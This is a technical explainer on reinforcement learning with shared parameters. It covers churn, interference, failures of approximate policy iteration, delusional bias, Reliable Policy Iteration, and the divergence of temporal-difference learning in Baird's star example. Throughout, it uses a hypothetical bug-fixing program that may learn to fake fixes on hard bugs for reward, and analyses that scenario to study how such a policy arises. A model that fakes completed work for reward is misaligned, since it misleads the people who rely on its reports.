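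Their method, CHAIN, draws a second batch of states at each step and penalizes changes in the network's outputs on that batch, which makes the learner slightly more like a table. They tried it with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that discourages large changes in action probabilities, but only in the states in its current batch. The policy can therefore change more than intended in all the others. With networks four times the usual width, adding CHAIN raised PPO's average return on a simulated four-legged robot from 3,014 to 4,917.

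Better exploration might have caused part of that gain. Offline learning rules this out because the learner works from a fixed data set and never explores. Tang and Berseth applied their policy penalty to an offline method on six maze tasks, and the mean score rose in five and fell in one. The standard errors ranged from about 3 to 12 points, and most of the gains were under 10, so the individual results are uncertain. Still, they suggest that some churn harms learning itself.

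Changes in states that the program rarely visits are more worrying for the designer. Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, tracked PPO's training in Four Rooms, a small grid world where the agent moves in its intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise at random. Performance collapsed around the 80th round of training. The value network had overestimated some rarely visited areas, and the policy there got worse. Later updates steered the agent away from those areas, so the value network lacked the data it needed to correct its estimates. Random moves still carried the agent into them, where it acted badly, and PPO did not settle on the optimal policy.

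A variant that kept the evaluated policy fixed until its value estimates stabilized did reach the optimum. This suggests that both parameter sharing and inaccurate values in rarely visited states contributed to the collapse. One small grid world can't show how common the pattern is, but as in the two-state example, the loss fell on states that contributed little data.

Churn can also worsen over a long run. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, studied agents that face a sequence of tasks and gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. As this happened, churn increased and the rank of the kernel matrix fell. A lower rank means fewer independent patterns of change, so the learner is less able to adjust one state separately from the rest. Penalizing churn slowed the loss of rank and improved learning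 on four families of benchmarks. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* proposes changing the network's layers for the same purpose.

### Generalization comes from the same kernel

Under the kernel formula, a network can also improve at a state s it has never visited, because the terms for similar states remain in the sum even though ρ(s) = 0. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that good performance in large observation spaces often requires some generalization of this kind.

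Sharing parameters helps in the two-state example if one sign changes, so that the logit is θ in both states. The first gradient step then raises both logits by 0.25η, whereas a table would raise the logit in state 2 by only 0.025η. Honest behaviour on hard bugs improves ten times as fast, mostly from experience with easy ones. With the same reward function, sharing can therefore help or harm state 2, depending on the sign of the kernel.

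Researchers call this side effect interference. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, define it as the inner product of two gradients. Interference is constructive when this product is positive and destructive when it is negative. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead measures how an update changes the squared error on other transitions, because the inner product only approximates this change and takes more computation.

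Bengio and colleagues found signs that bootstrapping learners have too little interference between states, rather than too much. They updated networks on one moment of an Atari game and measured the change in error up to 30 steps before and after it. When the targets came from an already trained network or from full returns, the update also reduced the error at nearby moments. With ordinary Q-learning, the effect on nearby moments was more than ten times smaller, and for some optimizers it was slightly harmful. They conclude that bootstrapping pushes networks towards memorizing individual states, somewhat as a table does.

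The finding by Bengio and colleagues need not conflict with the high churn in Atari agents, because they measured changes in error, whereas churn is measured by changes in which action ranks highest. When two actions have almost the same estimated value, a tiny change can switch their order. A network can therefore generalize too little to learn efficiently and still lack the independence between states that the tabular proofs require.

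A single update to a shared network can reduce the loss on some tasks and increase it on others. *MorphAct* (2026) took one gradient step on a batch from one robot-manipulation task, tested the network on 64 other tasks, and restarted from the same network for the next batch. All 260 steps reduced the loss on their own batch, but each increased it on 22 to 46 of the other tasks, with a median of 32, or half. Each step was deliberately limited to data from one task. Training on mixed batches would cancel some of the damage, but tasks with little data would have little weight in the mixture.

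Changing these weights can reverse the result even when two objectives agree on every individual case. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) shows this for language models, where prompts correspond to states. One objective is the chance p of solving a prompt in a single attempt, and the other is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For any single prompt, the gradients of the two objectives point in the same direction, but the second is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times the first. With k = 4, a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time gets 729 times the weight of one that it solves 90% of the time. If improving the hard prompts harms the others, training for success in k attempts can lower the average chance of success in a single attempt.

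The amount of interference also depends on the training method. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues that interference is much smaller when a language model learns by reinforcement from its own answers than when it imitates expert answers, partly because imitation requires larger changes that overlap more between tasks. Some interference still occurs with reinforcement learning. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that when a model was trained by reinforcement on one domain and then another, the second stage made it worse at the first domain, and the first stage could limit what it learned in the second. A model trained on mathematics and then chat scored 9.6 points lower on chat than one trained on chat alone. With the order reversed, the model scored 1.3 points lower on mathematics than one trained on mathematics alone.

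## What happens to policy iteration when values are approximated?

A learner whose states share parameters can still run policy iteration, with a fitted value function in place of the table. This is approximate policy iteration. In the version that Young and Sutton study, the learner fits its values to the current policy π by choosing the parameters w that minimize

Σₛ d^π(s) [ V_w(s) − V^π(s) ]²

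where d^π(s) is the share of its time that π spends in state s.

A state that π never visits has zero weight in this sum, so its fitted value is whatever the shared parameters happen to produce. Yet the greedy step can depend on that value, because evaluating an action π doesn't take requires the value of the state that action leads to, which π may never visit.

### How the loop can settle on the worst policy

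In Young and Sutton's worst-case example, each episode starts in state A, where the program chooses between a left path through B and D and a right path through C and E. There are no other choices and no discounting. The three rewards are 0, 1 and −1 on the left path and 0, −1 and 3 on the right path, for totals of 0 and 2. The true values of the later states, which count only the rewards still to come, are B = 0, D = −1, C = 2 and E = 3.

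The value function has three parameters, one for the value of A, one for the value shared by B and E, and one for the value shared by C and D.

Suppose the learner starts by going left. It visits B and D, and the fit gives them their true values, 0 and −1. Because of the sharing, E also gets 0 and C also gets −1. At A, the learner compares B, which is worth 0, with C, which seems to be worth −1, so it keeps going left.

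Now suppose the learner starts by going right. The fit gives C and E their true values, 2 and 3, which also sets D to 2 and B to 3. Left now seems to lead to a state worth 3 and right to a state worth 2, so the learner switches to left and never switches back. Whichever way it starts, it ends with a policy worth 0 when one worth 2 was available.

The policy class includes the better policy, because going right is greedy whenever the number for C and D is higher than the number for B and E. Under either policy, the fit is exact on every state the policy visits. The example has no noise or bootstrapping.

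Trying both actions at A doesn't help either. If the program goes right with probability ρ, the fitted value is 3ρ + 0(1 − ρ) = 3ρ for B and E, and 2ρ − (1 − ρ) = 3ρ − 1 for C and D. Left therefore looks better by 1 at every ρ. A table would fix the problem because B and C would have separate entries, 0 and 2.

### Two other outcomes of the same loop

Young and Sutton give two more examples with the same states and sharing, changing only the values of D and E. B is still worth 0 and C is still worth 2, so going right is still better by 2.

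| Example | D | E | Left against right, fitted to left | Left against right, fitted to right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | 1 | 3 | 0 against 1 | 3 against 2 | alternates forever |
| Two fixed points | −1 | −1 | 0 against −1 | −1 against 2 | keeps its starting policy |
| Worst case | −1 | 3 | 0 against −1 | 3 against 2 | always ends on left |

In the oscillating example, each policy's fitted values make the other policy look better, whereas in the example with two fixed points, they make that same policy look better. In the second example, a program that starts with a random choice at A ends on the worse policy if its initial probability of going right is ¼ or less.

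These results carry over to methods that bootstrap. Young and Sutton prove that approximate value iteration, which fits its values to bootstrapped targets on the visited states, has the same fixed points in all three examples. They also ran Q-learning and two actor-critic methods 30 times each on the worst-case example. Actor-critic methods adjust a policy gradually while learning a value function; one of the two learned values from full returns and the other bootstrapped. All three algorithms consistently converged to going left. Q-learning moved towards the better policy at first, but its performance dropped suddenly as its value estimates became more accurate for the states it was visiting.

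On the oscillating example, Q-learning kept switching between the two actions, whereas the actor-critic methods settled on a random mixture of them that made the estimates for B and C about equal. The formulas for these estimates, 3ρ and 1 + ρ, are equal at ρ = ½. The average return is then 1, half of what going right would earn. Changing the policy gradually therefore restores convergence in this example, but to a mediocre policy.

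### Does a neural network avoid this?

In those examples the sharing is built in, but a network might learn to tell B from E. Young and Sutton tested this with DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, on a modified problem in which every state has its own range of inputs along a line. They ordered the ranges so that a very small network would have to treat some states alike. A network with two hidden threshold units can cut the line into three intervals, which is enough to value the three states on one path correctly. Fitting the right path then puts E and B in the same interval, and fitting the left path does the same to D and C. Young and Sutton actually used smooth units, which behave much like threshold units once the fit is good.

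With four hidden units, the network reached good performance on all three problems, although very slowly on the worst-case problem. With two units, it oscillated on the first problem and earned less reward. On the problem with two fixed points, many runs first approached the worse policy, but all 30 eventually reached the better one. On the worst-case problem, 23 of 30 runs ended with values that favour the worse policy, and the other seven oscillated.

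Extra capacity fixed the problem in this experiment. How far that result applies to large networks depends on what they have to represent. Young and Sutton note that an Atari game occupies 2 to 4 kilobytes, while agents that play it can use more than 4,000 kilobytes of parameters, and they expect future agents to face worlds much larger than themselves. They also expect some of the effect to remain in large networks, because training never completes the fit. Their experiment doesn't test that claim, since the larger network did well.

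### Oscillation, chattering and bounded weights

One can plot the three examples on a plane, with the fitted value of B and E on the horizontal axis and that of C and D on the vertical axis. The diagonal separates the points where left is greedy from those where right is greedy. Each policy has a target, the point that fits its own returns, and is stable only if that target lies on the side where the policy is greedy. In the oscillating example, left's target (0, 1) lies on right's side and right's target (3, 2) lies on left's side, so neither policy is stable.

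A learner that takes small steps moves towards one target until it crosses the diagonal, then turns towards the other, rather than jumping between them. In this example, the two movements balance at (1.5, 1.5). The parameters settle close to that point, while the greedy policy keeps switching between one with a return of 0 and one with a return of 2. Learning would appear to have converged if we looked only at the value estimates.

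In 1996, Gordon described this behaviour in the algorithm SARSA(0) and called it chattering. SARSA(0) moves Q(s,a) towards r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the program actually takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the highest-valued action. Gordon's later paper *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* proves that, under certain conditions, the weights of SARSA(0) converge with probability 1 to a bounded region, so they may oscillate but do not diverge.

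The proof assumes a linear value function, episodes that always end, and step sizes that shrink as in the tabular theorem. It also assumes that the policy changes only between episodes and always explores a little. During any one episode, SARSA(0) is then evaluating a fixed policy π. Its average update has the form

w ← w − η(A_π w − b_π)

where the matrix A_π and the vector b_π depend only on the policy. Gordon uses the fact that A_π is positive definite, so for small η the update moves w closer to that policy's own target, the point where A_π w = b_π. A finite problem has finitely many greedy policies and so finitely many targets. A large enough sphere contains them all with room to spare, and outside it the average update points inwards whichever policy is in force. The weights can wander among the targets but can't escape.

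Gordon says the region is too large to give much reason to believe the learned values are useful. He suggests that the bound could be much tighter if only a few policies are ever greedy after an initial period, as often happens in practice. The proof also covers V(0), a similar method that learns state values. The backgammon program TD-Gammon used V(0) with a nonlinear network, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Q-learning has no such guarantee, because its weights can grow without bound even with linear values.

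*Pathologies of Approximate Policy Iteration in Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2011) gives two causes of trouble in the fitting step. First, the weights in the fit depend on the policy under evaluation, as in Young and Sutton's examples. Second, the projection may not be monotone, so raising the values to be fitted can lower some of the fitted values. Such a projection can reverse the inequalities that the policy improvement theorem relies on.

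How well the approximation fits the true values is also a poor guide to how good the next policy will be. Adding the same large constant to every state's value makes the fit much worse but, as Bertsekas notes, doesn't change the next greedy policy. In the worst-case example, the approximation fits the visited states perfectly, yet the next policy is bad.

Results on Tetris give some idea of how far approximate policy iteration can fall short. Bertsekas reports that it reached average scores of 3,000 to 6,000 with 22 hand-designed features, while random search methods later reached 600,000 to 900,000. Oscillation can't fully explain the gap, because a policy-gradient method and methods based on linear programming also scored between 3,000 and 6,000.

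### Values that no single policy can collect

Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) identified a related problem in Q-learning and approximate value iteration, which they called delusional bias. Young and Sutton explain that the learner bootstraps from a sequence of actions that no single greedy policy in its class can carry out.

In a constructed example, action a in state 1 leads to state 2 with no reward, and action b in state 1 ends the episode with a reward of 1. In state 2, action a earns 10 and action b earns 0. The optimal policy chooses a in both states and earns 10. But suppose the states share a parameter that raises the preference for a in one state and lowers it in the other, so that the greedy policy never chooses a in both. The best remaining policy chooses b in state 1 and earns 1.

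Under that policy, action a is greedy in state 2, and the learner values it at about 10. Q-learning therefore sets a target of about 10 for action a in state 1, which moves the shared parameter towards choosing a there. If the parameter moves far enough for a to become greedy in state 1, b becomes greedy in state 2 and the learner earns 0. Data from state 2 move the parameter in the opposite direction, so the outcome depends on how often each state appears. No policy the learner could follow would earn the target of 10 from state 1.

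With a table, taking the maximum in state 2 is harmless, because the learner can change its choice in state 1 without changing its choice in state 2. Young and Sutton see delusional bias as closely related to their own examples, which show that similar failures can occur without bootstrapping. Policy-gradient methods that learn from full returns avoid these failures because they follow the gradient of the average return itself.

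### How much can approximation cost?

Approximate policy iteration has a guarantee if the fitted values are accurate in every state. Suppose each fit V̂ satisfies |V̂(s) − V^π(s)| ≤ δ for all s, including the states that π never visits. Here δ bounds the error of the fit and is no longer the error in a single update. Let T_πV be the value of taking one step under π and then collecting V, discounted by γ.

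Let π′ be greedy for V̂. Replacing V^π with V̂ one step ahead changes the result by at most γδ, and π′ is at least as good as π when both are judged by V̂. So in every state

T_π′V^π ≥ T_π′V̂ − γδ ≥ T_πV̂ − γδ ≥ T_πV^π − 2γδ = V^π − 2γδ

Following π′ for one step and then returning to π therefore loses at most 2γδ. Following π′ forever can repeat this loss at every step, for a discounted total of at most 2γδ/(1 − γ). When δ = 0, this is the policy improvement theorem.

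Now let L be the largest shortfall from the optimal value in any state. Without errors, a round of policy iteration would reduce it to at most γL. With errors, the same kind of calculation gives

new L ≤ γL + 2γδ/(1 − γ)

After many rounds, the shortfall is at most the value at which this inequality becomes an equation, which is

2γδ/(1 − γ)²

When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, values can't exceed 10, so with δ = 0.01 the bound on the shortfall, 1.8, is informative. With γ = 0.99 and the same δ, the bound is 198, but values can't exceed 100, so it rules out no policy. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 10 at γ = 0.99, every fitted value would have to be within about 0.0005 of the true value.

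Accuracy in every state is also a demanding assumption. In the worst-case example, the fit to either policy is wrong by 3 on both states of the other path, although the two policies differ in value by only 2. Young and Sutton, citing Munos (2003), say that most practical algorithms don't limit the error over all states. Munos derived bounds from average squared errors instead, but these bounds need further conditions.

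The bound is a worst case, and approximate policy iteration often does much better. A learner can also reduce the effect of errors in its fitted values by looking further ahead when it compares actions. If it looks h steps ahead with a correct model, an error in a value at the end of the search is multiplied by γʰ. This factor shrinks slowly when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, ten steps leave 90% of the error, and 100 steps leave 37%.

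In the worst-case example, the learner still chooses left when it looks two steps ahead. With values fitted to the left policy, left scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 and right scores 0 − 1 + 0 = −1. With values fitted to the right policy, left scores 3 and right scores 2. Looking three steps ahead reaches the end of the episode, so the learner compares the true totals, 0 for left and 2 for right, and chooses right.

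A single step would be enough for the bug-fixing program. Fixing and faking lead to the same next state, so that state's fitted value cancels when the two are compared, and a program given the rewards would choose fixing however bad its values were. A network that stores action values can still choose wrongly, because it must also estimate the difference in reward.

Eshwar and colleagues also cite a 2021 result by Winnicki and colleagues that value estimates fitted by least squares can diverge unless the lookahead is longer than a threshold that depends on the problem. They add that even with a table, looking several steps ahead can make the estimates diverge if the learner only partly evaluates each policy.

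### A lower bound that never falls

Eshwar and colleagues change the evaluation step instead. Their method, Reliable Policy Iteration (RPI), doesn't look for the values closest to the truth. It keeps an estimate f of the action values that is never too high. Given the current estimate f_k and policy π, it chooses the f in its function class that is farthest from f_k, subject to

T_πf ≥ f ≥ f_k at every state-action pair

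where T_π is now the same one-step operation applied to action values. The policy then becomes greedy for the new f, as in ordinary policy iteration.

The left-hand inequality makes f a lower bound on the policy's true value, Q^π. The operator T_π preserves inequalities, so applying it repeatedly to both sides gives f ≤ T_πf ≤ T_π²f ≤ …, which converges to Q^π. If the new policy π′ is greedy for f, then T_π′f ≥ T_πf ≥ f, so f also satisfies the constraint for π′. The learner can therefore always keep f if it finds no better estimate.

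The right-hand inequality ensures that the value estimate f never decreases from one round to the next at any state-action pair. The policy's true value, Q^π, can still decrease between rounds, but never below f, so RPI restores only part of the tabular guarantee. With a full table, f equals Q^π in every round, and RPI is identical to standard policy iteration.

A guaranteed minimum in each state is still the kind of assurance the designer of the bug-fixing program wants. Always faking is worth 2 in a hard session, so if the lower bound for the program's chosen action there rose above 2, the program could not be faking every hard bug, however rare hard sessions were. But the theorem doesn't ensure that the bound will rise that far.

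Eshwar and colleagues prove that f converges, and that the final policy falls short of the optimum by at most the largest remaining gap between f and Tf, divided by 1 − γ. If the function class always allows a slightly higher estimate, the gap between f and Tf closes for at least one state-action pair, but it may stay large for the others. The constraint T_πf ≥ f is also stricter than a lower bound requires. As *Reliable Policy Iteration* (2025) notes, an estimate can lie below Q^π everywhere and still violate it.

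The theorem holds for linear and nonlinear function classes, but it requires a finite problem, a known model, a constraint for every state-action pair, and a starting estimate that satisfies T_πf ≥ f. In a linear model with a constant feature, subtracting a large enough number from all the estimates satisfies the last condition but makes the starting bound very low.

Eshwar and colleagues show the benefit and the drawback in a three-state example with γ = 0.9. In two of the states, the program can stay, for a reward of −1 per step, or jump, for a reward of −2, to a third state where the reward is −10 per step forever. Always staying is worth −10 and jumping is worth −92. In their model, if the estimated value of staying is p, the estimated values of jumping and of the third state must both be 2p + 15.

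If the initial policy is to always stay, an ordinary fit to the visited pairs sets p to −10. This gives jumping an estimate of −5, and the greedy step lowers the program's return from −10 to −92. RPI starts at p = −57.5. The constraint in the third state prevents p from rising, and the rule against falling estimates prevents it from falling. So f can't change, and the program keeps staying.

RPI avoided the damage, but the starting policy was already optimal. RPI also did not improve its estimate, which remained 47.5 below the true value of staying. If the program had started with the jumping policy, RPI could not have begun, because no value of p meets the starting condition for that policy.

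### The conservative variant and the experiments

Conservative RPI keeps this evaluation step but moves only part of the way to the greedy policy. The new policy follows the greedy one with probability α and the old one otherwise. Eshwar and colleagues derive a lower bound on how far the new policy's average value exceeds the average of f. In its simplest form, the bound is

c₀ + c₁α − c₂α²

where c₀ measures how far f lies below T_πf, c₁ is the estimated advantage of the greedy policy, and c₂ allows for the new policy visiting different states. This form is highest at α = c₁/(2c₂), or at 1 if that is smaller. When the method can improve the bound by looking one step further, it uses a slightly different α.

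The guarantee compares the new policy's value with f, which may be well below the old policy's value, so it doesn't rule out a fall in the average return or in the return from a particular state. Trust-region methods, which developed from an earlier conservative form of policy iteration, have related guarantees.

A further theorem gives a bound on the shortfall in average return that shrinks in proportion to 1/k over k rounds, until it reaches a level set by the approximation error. The theorem holds if every policy along the way visits each state-action pair used by the optimal policy with at least some minimum frequency. The constants are so large that, with γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a minimum frequency of 1%, the bound takes about 29 million rounds to fall below 10, the highest possible return.

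In experiments with known models, Eshwar and colleagues report that RPI learned faster and reached better final policies than approximate versions of earlier methods on an inventory problem. On a 50-state chain with rare rewards, the conservative variant learned more slowly but often found a better final policy, although RPI did best on average across the two problems.

The deep-learning version can't check a constraint at every state-action pair, so it adds a penalty to the usual loss when an estimate in the sampled batch exceeds its target. It also drops the requirement that estimates never fall. Training strengthens the penalty when the constraint holds less than 75% of the time, so the method allows frequent violations and the theorem doesn't apply.

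Eshwar and colleagues added this penalty to DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, and compared it with ordinary DDPG on simulated robots over five runs. The gain was clearest on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, where the final return rose from 200 ± 34 to 320 ± 17. The return also rose from 565 ± 65 to 632 ± 50 on HalfCheetah and from 183 ± 8 to 208 ± 74 on the four-legged Ant. The HalfCheetah and Ant gains could be due to chance, because there were so few runs and the spreads were wide.

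In earlier tests, DQN with an RPI-style loss solved CartPole, a pole-balancing task, in about 14,800 steps on average over 25 runs, compared with 30,100 for ordinary DQN and 14,800 for PPO. The estimates from DQN with the RPI-style loss stayed below the measured returns 99% of the time, compared with 23% for ordinary DQN. Very low estimates would also stay below the returns, so the faster learning is better evidence that the method helps.

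## Why can value estimates grow without bound?

The estimates in Young and Sutton's examples were wrong, but they stayed finite. Estimates can also grow without limit, even when the policy never changes, every reward is zero and the model can represent the true values exactly.

### Two states and one weight

A standard example has two states and a single weight w. The model estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w. The first state always leads to the second, and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero and w = 0 represents them exactly.

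Suppose the learner updates only the first state. Its bootstrapped target is γ × 2w, so the error δ, which again means the error in a single update, is 2γw − w. The gradient of the first state's value is 1, and the update is

w ← w + η(2γ − 1)w = [1 + η(2γ − 1)] w

If γ is above ½, the multiplier is above 1, and w grows with every update unless it started at exactly zero.

With γ = 0.9, η = 0.1 and w = 10, the target is 18 and the error is 8, so w rises to 10.8. If the target had stayed at 18, the error would have shrunk to 7.2. But the update also raises the second state's value to 21.6, which moves the target to 19.44 and increases the error to 8.64. After 100 updates, w is about 22,000.

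Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it. Even the shrinking step sizes of the tabular theorem don't stop it, because they must add up to infinity, which makes the product of the multipliers infinite too. A table that received the same updates would have wrong values for both states, but they wouldn't grow without bound. The first state's value would move to 18 and stay there, because nothing would change the second state's value of 20.

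Updates at the second state can stop the growth. Let that state loop back to itself, again with zero reward. Its target is γ × 2w, its error is −2(1 − γ)w and its gradient is 2, so it contributes −4(1 − γ)w. If the learner updates both states equally often, the contributions add up to

(2γ − 1)w − 4(1 − γ)w = (6γ − 5)w

and w grows when γ is above 5/6. More generally, w grows when the first state's share of the updates is above 4(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ), which is one third at γ = 0.9 and only about 4% at γ = 0.99. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, works through the same two states at γ = 0.99 with 99% of the data coming from the first. The average update is then about 0.97ηw, so w moves away from zero from any other starting point.

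A program that follows these transitions leaves the first state after one step and stays in the second. Every update there multiplies w by 1 − 4η(1 − γ), which is below 1 for small step sizes. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, an update in the first state multiplies w by 1.08, and an update in the second multiplies it by 0.96. Two visits to the second state therefore more than undo the one visit to the first, so w shrinks on on-policy data. The estimates diverge only when the data contain too many transitions from the first state to the second relative to transitions from the second state to itself.

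### Baird's star

One weight for two states is a severe restriction, and the model's small size might seem to be the cause. Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, ruled that out with a problem of six states, in which every transition leads to state 6, including the one from state 6 itself. Every reward is zero. The model is

V(s) = w₀ + 2wₛ for states 1 to 5

V(6) = 2w₀ + w₆

This model is a lookup table plus one shared weight. With w₀ = 0, each of the other weights sets the value of only one state, so the model can represent any values, including the true ones, which are all zero.

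Let γ = 0.995 and η = 0.01, and let w₆ start at 10 and all other weights at 1. States 1 to 5 each have value 3, and state 6 has value 12. In one sweep, the learner computes an update for every state from these starting weights and adds the updates together.

Every state has the same target, 0.995 × 12 = 11.94. The error is 8.94 in each of the first five states and −0.06 in state 6. All six states change the shared weight, by a total of 0.01 × (5 × 8.94 − 2 × 0.06) ≈ 0.446. The weight w₆ falls by 0.0006. The new value of state 6 is therefore

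V(6) = 2 × 1.4458 + 9.9994 ≈ 12.89

The value estimate for state 6 was already too high, and updating that state alone would have lowered it by 0.003. Instead, updates from the other five states raised it by almost 0.9 through the shared weight. That increase raised the target for the five states' next updates.

| Sweeps | Value of states 1 to 5 | Value of state 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 12 |
| 1 | 3.80 | 12.89 |
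| 10 | 11.4 | 21.3 |
| 100 | 131 | 154 |
| 1,000 | about 261,000 | about 285,000 |

Whether this happens depends on γ. Write a for the common value of states 1 to 5 and b for the value of state 6. In the terms of the kernel k(s,s′), the dot product of two states' gradients, k is 5 for each state with itself, 1 between any two of the first five, and 2 between any of those and state 6. Adding up the effects of all six errors gives the change in one sweep:

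Δa = η[ −9a + (11γ − 2)b ]

Δb = η[ −10a + (15γ − 5)b ]

The coefficients form the matrix [[−9, 11γ − 2], [−10, 15γ − 5]]. Its two eigenvalues determine how fast the solutions of this system grow or shrink. Their sum is the sum of the diagonal entries, 15γ − 14, and their product is the determinant, 25(1 − γ). Since the determinant is positive, the eigenvalues are either real with the same sign or complex with the same real part, so the sign of their sum determines whether the solutions grow or shrink. With small steps, the values shrink to zero when γ is below 14/15, or about 0.933, and grow without bound when it is above. At γ = 0.995, they eventually double about every 91 sweeps.

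An update in the wrong direction doesn't always lead to divergence. At γ = 0.9, the first sweep from the same start raises the value of state 6 from 12 to 12.72, but over many sweeps all the values converge to zero.

The number of outer states also matters, because together they have to outweigh state 6's own correction. With n outer states, the same calculation gives a threshold of (n + 9)/(2n + 5). Four outer states would not cause divergence at any γ below 1. As n grows, the threshold falls towards ½, which was the threshold for the two-state learner when it updated only the first state. Sutton and Barto's textbook version has seven states, six of them outer, so its threshold is 15/17, or about 0.88.

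The textbook version also shows how such data could arise. The policy that collects the data visits all seven states equally often, while the evaluated policy would go to the seventh state and stay there. In Baird's original, data from the evaluated policy would likewise come almost entirely from state 6. If the learner updated only that state, its value would fall steadily to zero. With the starting weights above, the values of the other five states would settle at −1.8, which is wrong but bounded.

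### The backup and the projection

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, explained why the mix of data makes this difference. Temporal-difference learning updates values towards bootstrapped targets. It alternates between the backup T_π, which computes the targets, and the projection Π, which fits the model to them as closely as possible. The closest fit depends on how often each state appears in the data.

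In the two-state example with the loop, take w = 1 and γ = 0.9, so the values are 1 and 2. The backup turns them into 1.8 and 1.8. The largest error has fallen from 2 to 1.8, as the tabular contraction guarantees. If both states count equally, the projection picks the w that minimizes

(w − 1.8)² + (2w − 1.8)²

The minimum is at w = 1.08, which gives fitted values of 1.08 and 2.16. The second state's value is now above both targets. The fit has multiplied the largest error by 1.2, but the backup can offset a factor of only 1/γ ≈ 1.11. Each further round multiplies w by 1.08. For general γ the multiplier is 6γ/5, so the threshold for growth is again γ = 5/6. If the fit counts only the second state, it sets 2w = 1.8 and w falls to 0.9.

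On-policy data remove the problem for every linear model. Let d(s) be the share of its time that the policy π spends in state s in the long run, and measure the size of a value function by the weighted norm

‖V‖_d = √( Σₛ d(s) V(s)² )

Suppose two value functions V and U differ by e(s) in each state. After the backup, they differ by γ times the average of e(s′) over the next states. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

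‖T_πV − T_πU‖²_d ≤ γ² Σₛ d(s) E[ e(s′)² | s ] = γ² Σₛ′ d(s′) e(s′)² = γ² ‖V − U‖²_d

The step after the inequality needs on-policy weights. If the current state is distributed according to d, so is the next one, because d describes the policy's long-run behaviour. The backup is therefore a contraction in this norm. In a linear model, the representable values form a flat surface, and projecting two points onto it never moves them farther apart if the projection uses the same weights as the norm. The combined operator ΠT_π then multiplies distances by at most γ, so it has exactly one fixed point.

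With other weights ρ, the argument fails because the next states need not be distributed according to ρ. In the two-state example with equal weights, the backup raises the average square of the values 1 and 2 from 2.5 to 3.24, so the backup itself is an expansion in the norm that the projection uses.

In Baird's star, the model can represent any values, so the projection changes nothing and does not explain the divergence. A learner that fully fitted each sweep's targets before computing new ones would be running exact value iteration and would converge. The estimates diverge because each sweep takes only a small step, and the shared weight distributes that step badly among the states.

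On-policy weights make small steps safe too. When all rewards are zero, a small average update changes the squared length of the weight vector by approximately

2η Σₛ d(s) V(s) [ γE[V(s′) | s] − V(s) ]

Under on-policy state weighting, V(s) and V(s′) have the same average square, so the average of their product can't exceed it. The sum is then at most −(1 − γ)‖V‖²_d, so the weight vector gets shorter whatever the features are, unless V is already zero in every state with positive weight. In the first sweep of Baird's star, which weights all states equally, the corresponding sum is 5 × 3 × 8.94 − 12 × 0.06 ≈ 133, and the weight vector gets longer. With nonzero rewards, the same reasoning applies to the distance from the fixed point.

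### What the on-policy theorem guarantees

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy used this argument to prove that temporal-difference learning with a linear model converges with probability 1 to the fixed point of the combined operator. The data must come from one endless run of a fixed policy that keeps visiting every state, the features must be linearly independent, and the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate. For models with fewer parameters than states, this was the first such proof to also describe the limit and bound its error.

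Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, a shorter account of the same work, give the bound as

‖V̂ − V^π‖_d ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × ‖ΠV^π − V^π‖_d

Here V̂ is the value estimate that learning converges to, and the last factor is the smallest error any weights could achieve. The parameter λ sets how far the targets rely on observed rewards. At λ = 0 each target is one reward plus the learner's own estimate of later rewards, and at λ = 1 it is the full return. If the model can represent the true values, the right-hand side is zero, so learning finds them.

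Bootstrapping can magnify the approximation error. At γ = 0.9 and λ = 0, the final error can be up to 10 times the best possible error, so a best possible error of 0.1 allows a final error of 1. This error is a root-mean-square average weighted by visits, so a state that takes up 1% of the program's time could be wrong by 10, which is the full value of an honest easy session in the bug example. Raising λ to 0.9 lowers the multiplier from 10 to 1.9. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy take this as a strong sign that larger values of λ give more accurate results, though they cite experiments in which learning was faster with smaller values.

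They also proved that temporal-difference learning can diverge when the distribution of data over states is fixed in advance, without regard to how the process moves between them. For any such distribution over two or more states, and for γ close enough to 1, there is a process and a linear model for which learning diverges. This reconciled earlier positive and negative findings because, as Sutton had suggested, the published counterexamples all drew their states at frequencies unrelated to the dynamics of the process.

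No fixed mix of data is therefore safe for every problem, not even one that weights all states equally. The tabular theorem for Q-learning requires every action to be tried in every state infinitely often, whereas the linear theorem requires data that match the policy being evaluated, which may rarely visit some of those states. A learner that broadens its data to meet the tabular condition can lose the linear theorem's guarantee.

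Ordinary filtering can also produce mismatched data. Kang describes a method that economists use to infer people's preferences from logs of their choices. It chooses a reference action for each state, keeps only the transitions in which the person took that action, and bootstraps as if the person always took it. But the person's other actions also affected which states appear in the filtered log, so those states generally differ from the ones that someone who always took the reference action would visit. The contraction argument therefore doesn't apply to the filtered data.

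### Removing one part of the deadly triad

Divergence in these examples requires all three parts of the deadly triad: function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. It isn't caused by random noise, since the sweeps of Baird's star use exact averages, or by a changing policy or an unknown environment. Even planning with a perfect model counts as off-policy here if it updates all states equally often. For linear models, removing any one of the three parts prevents divergence.

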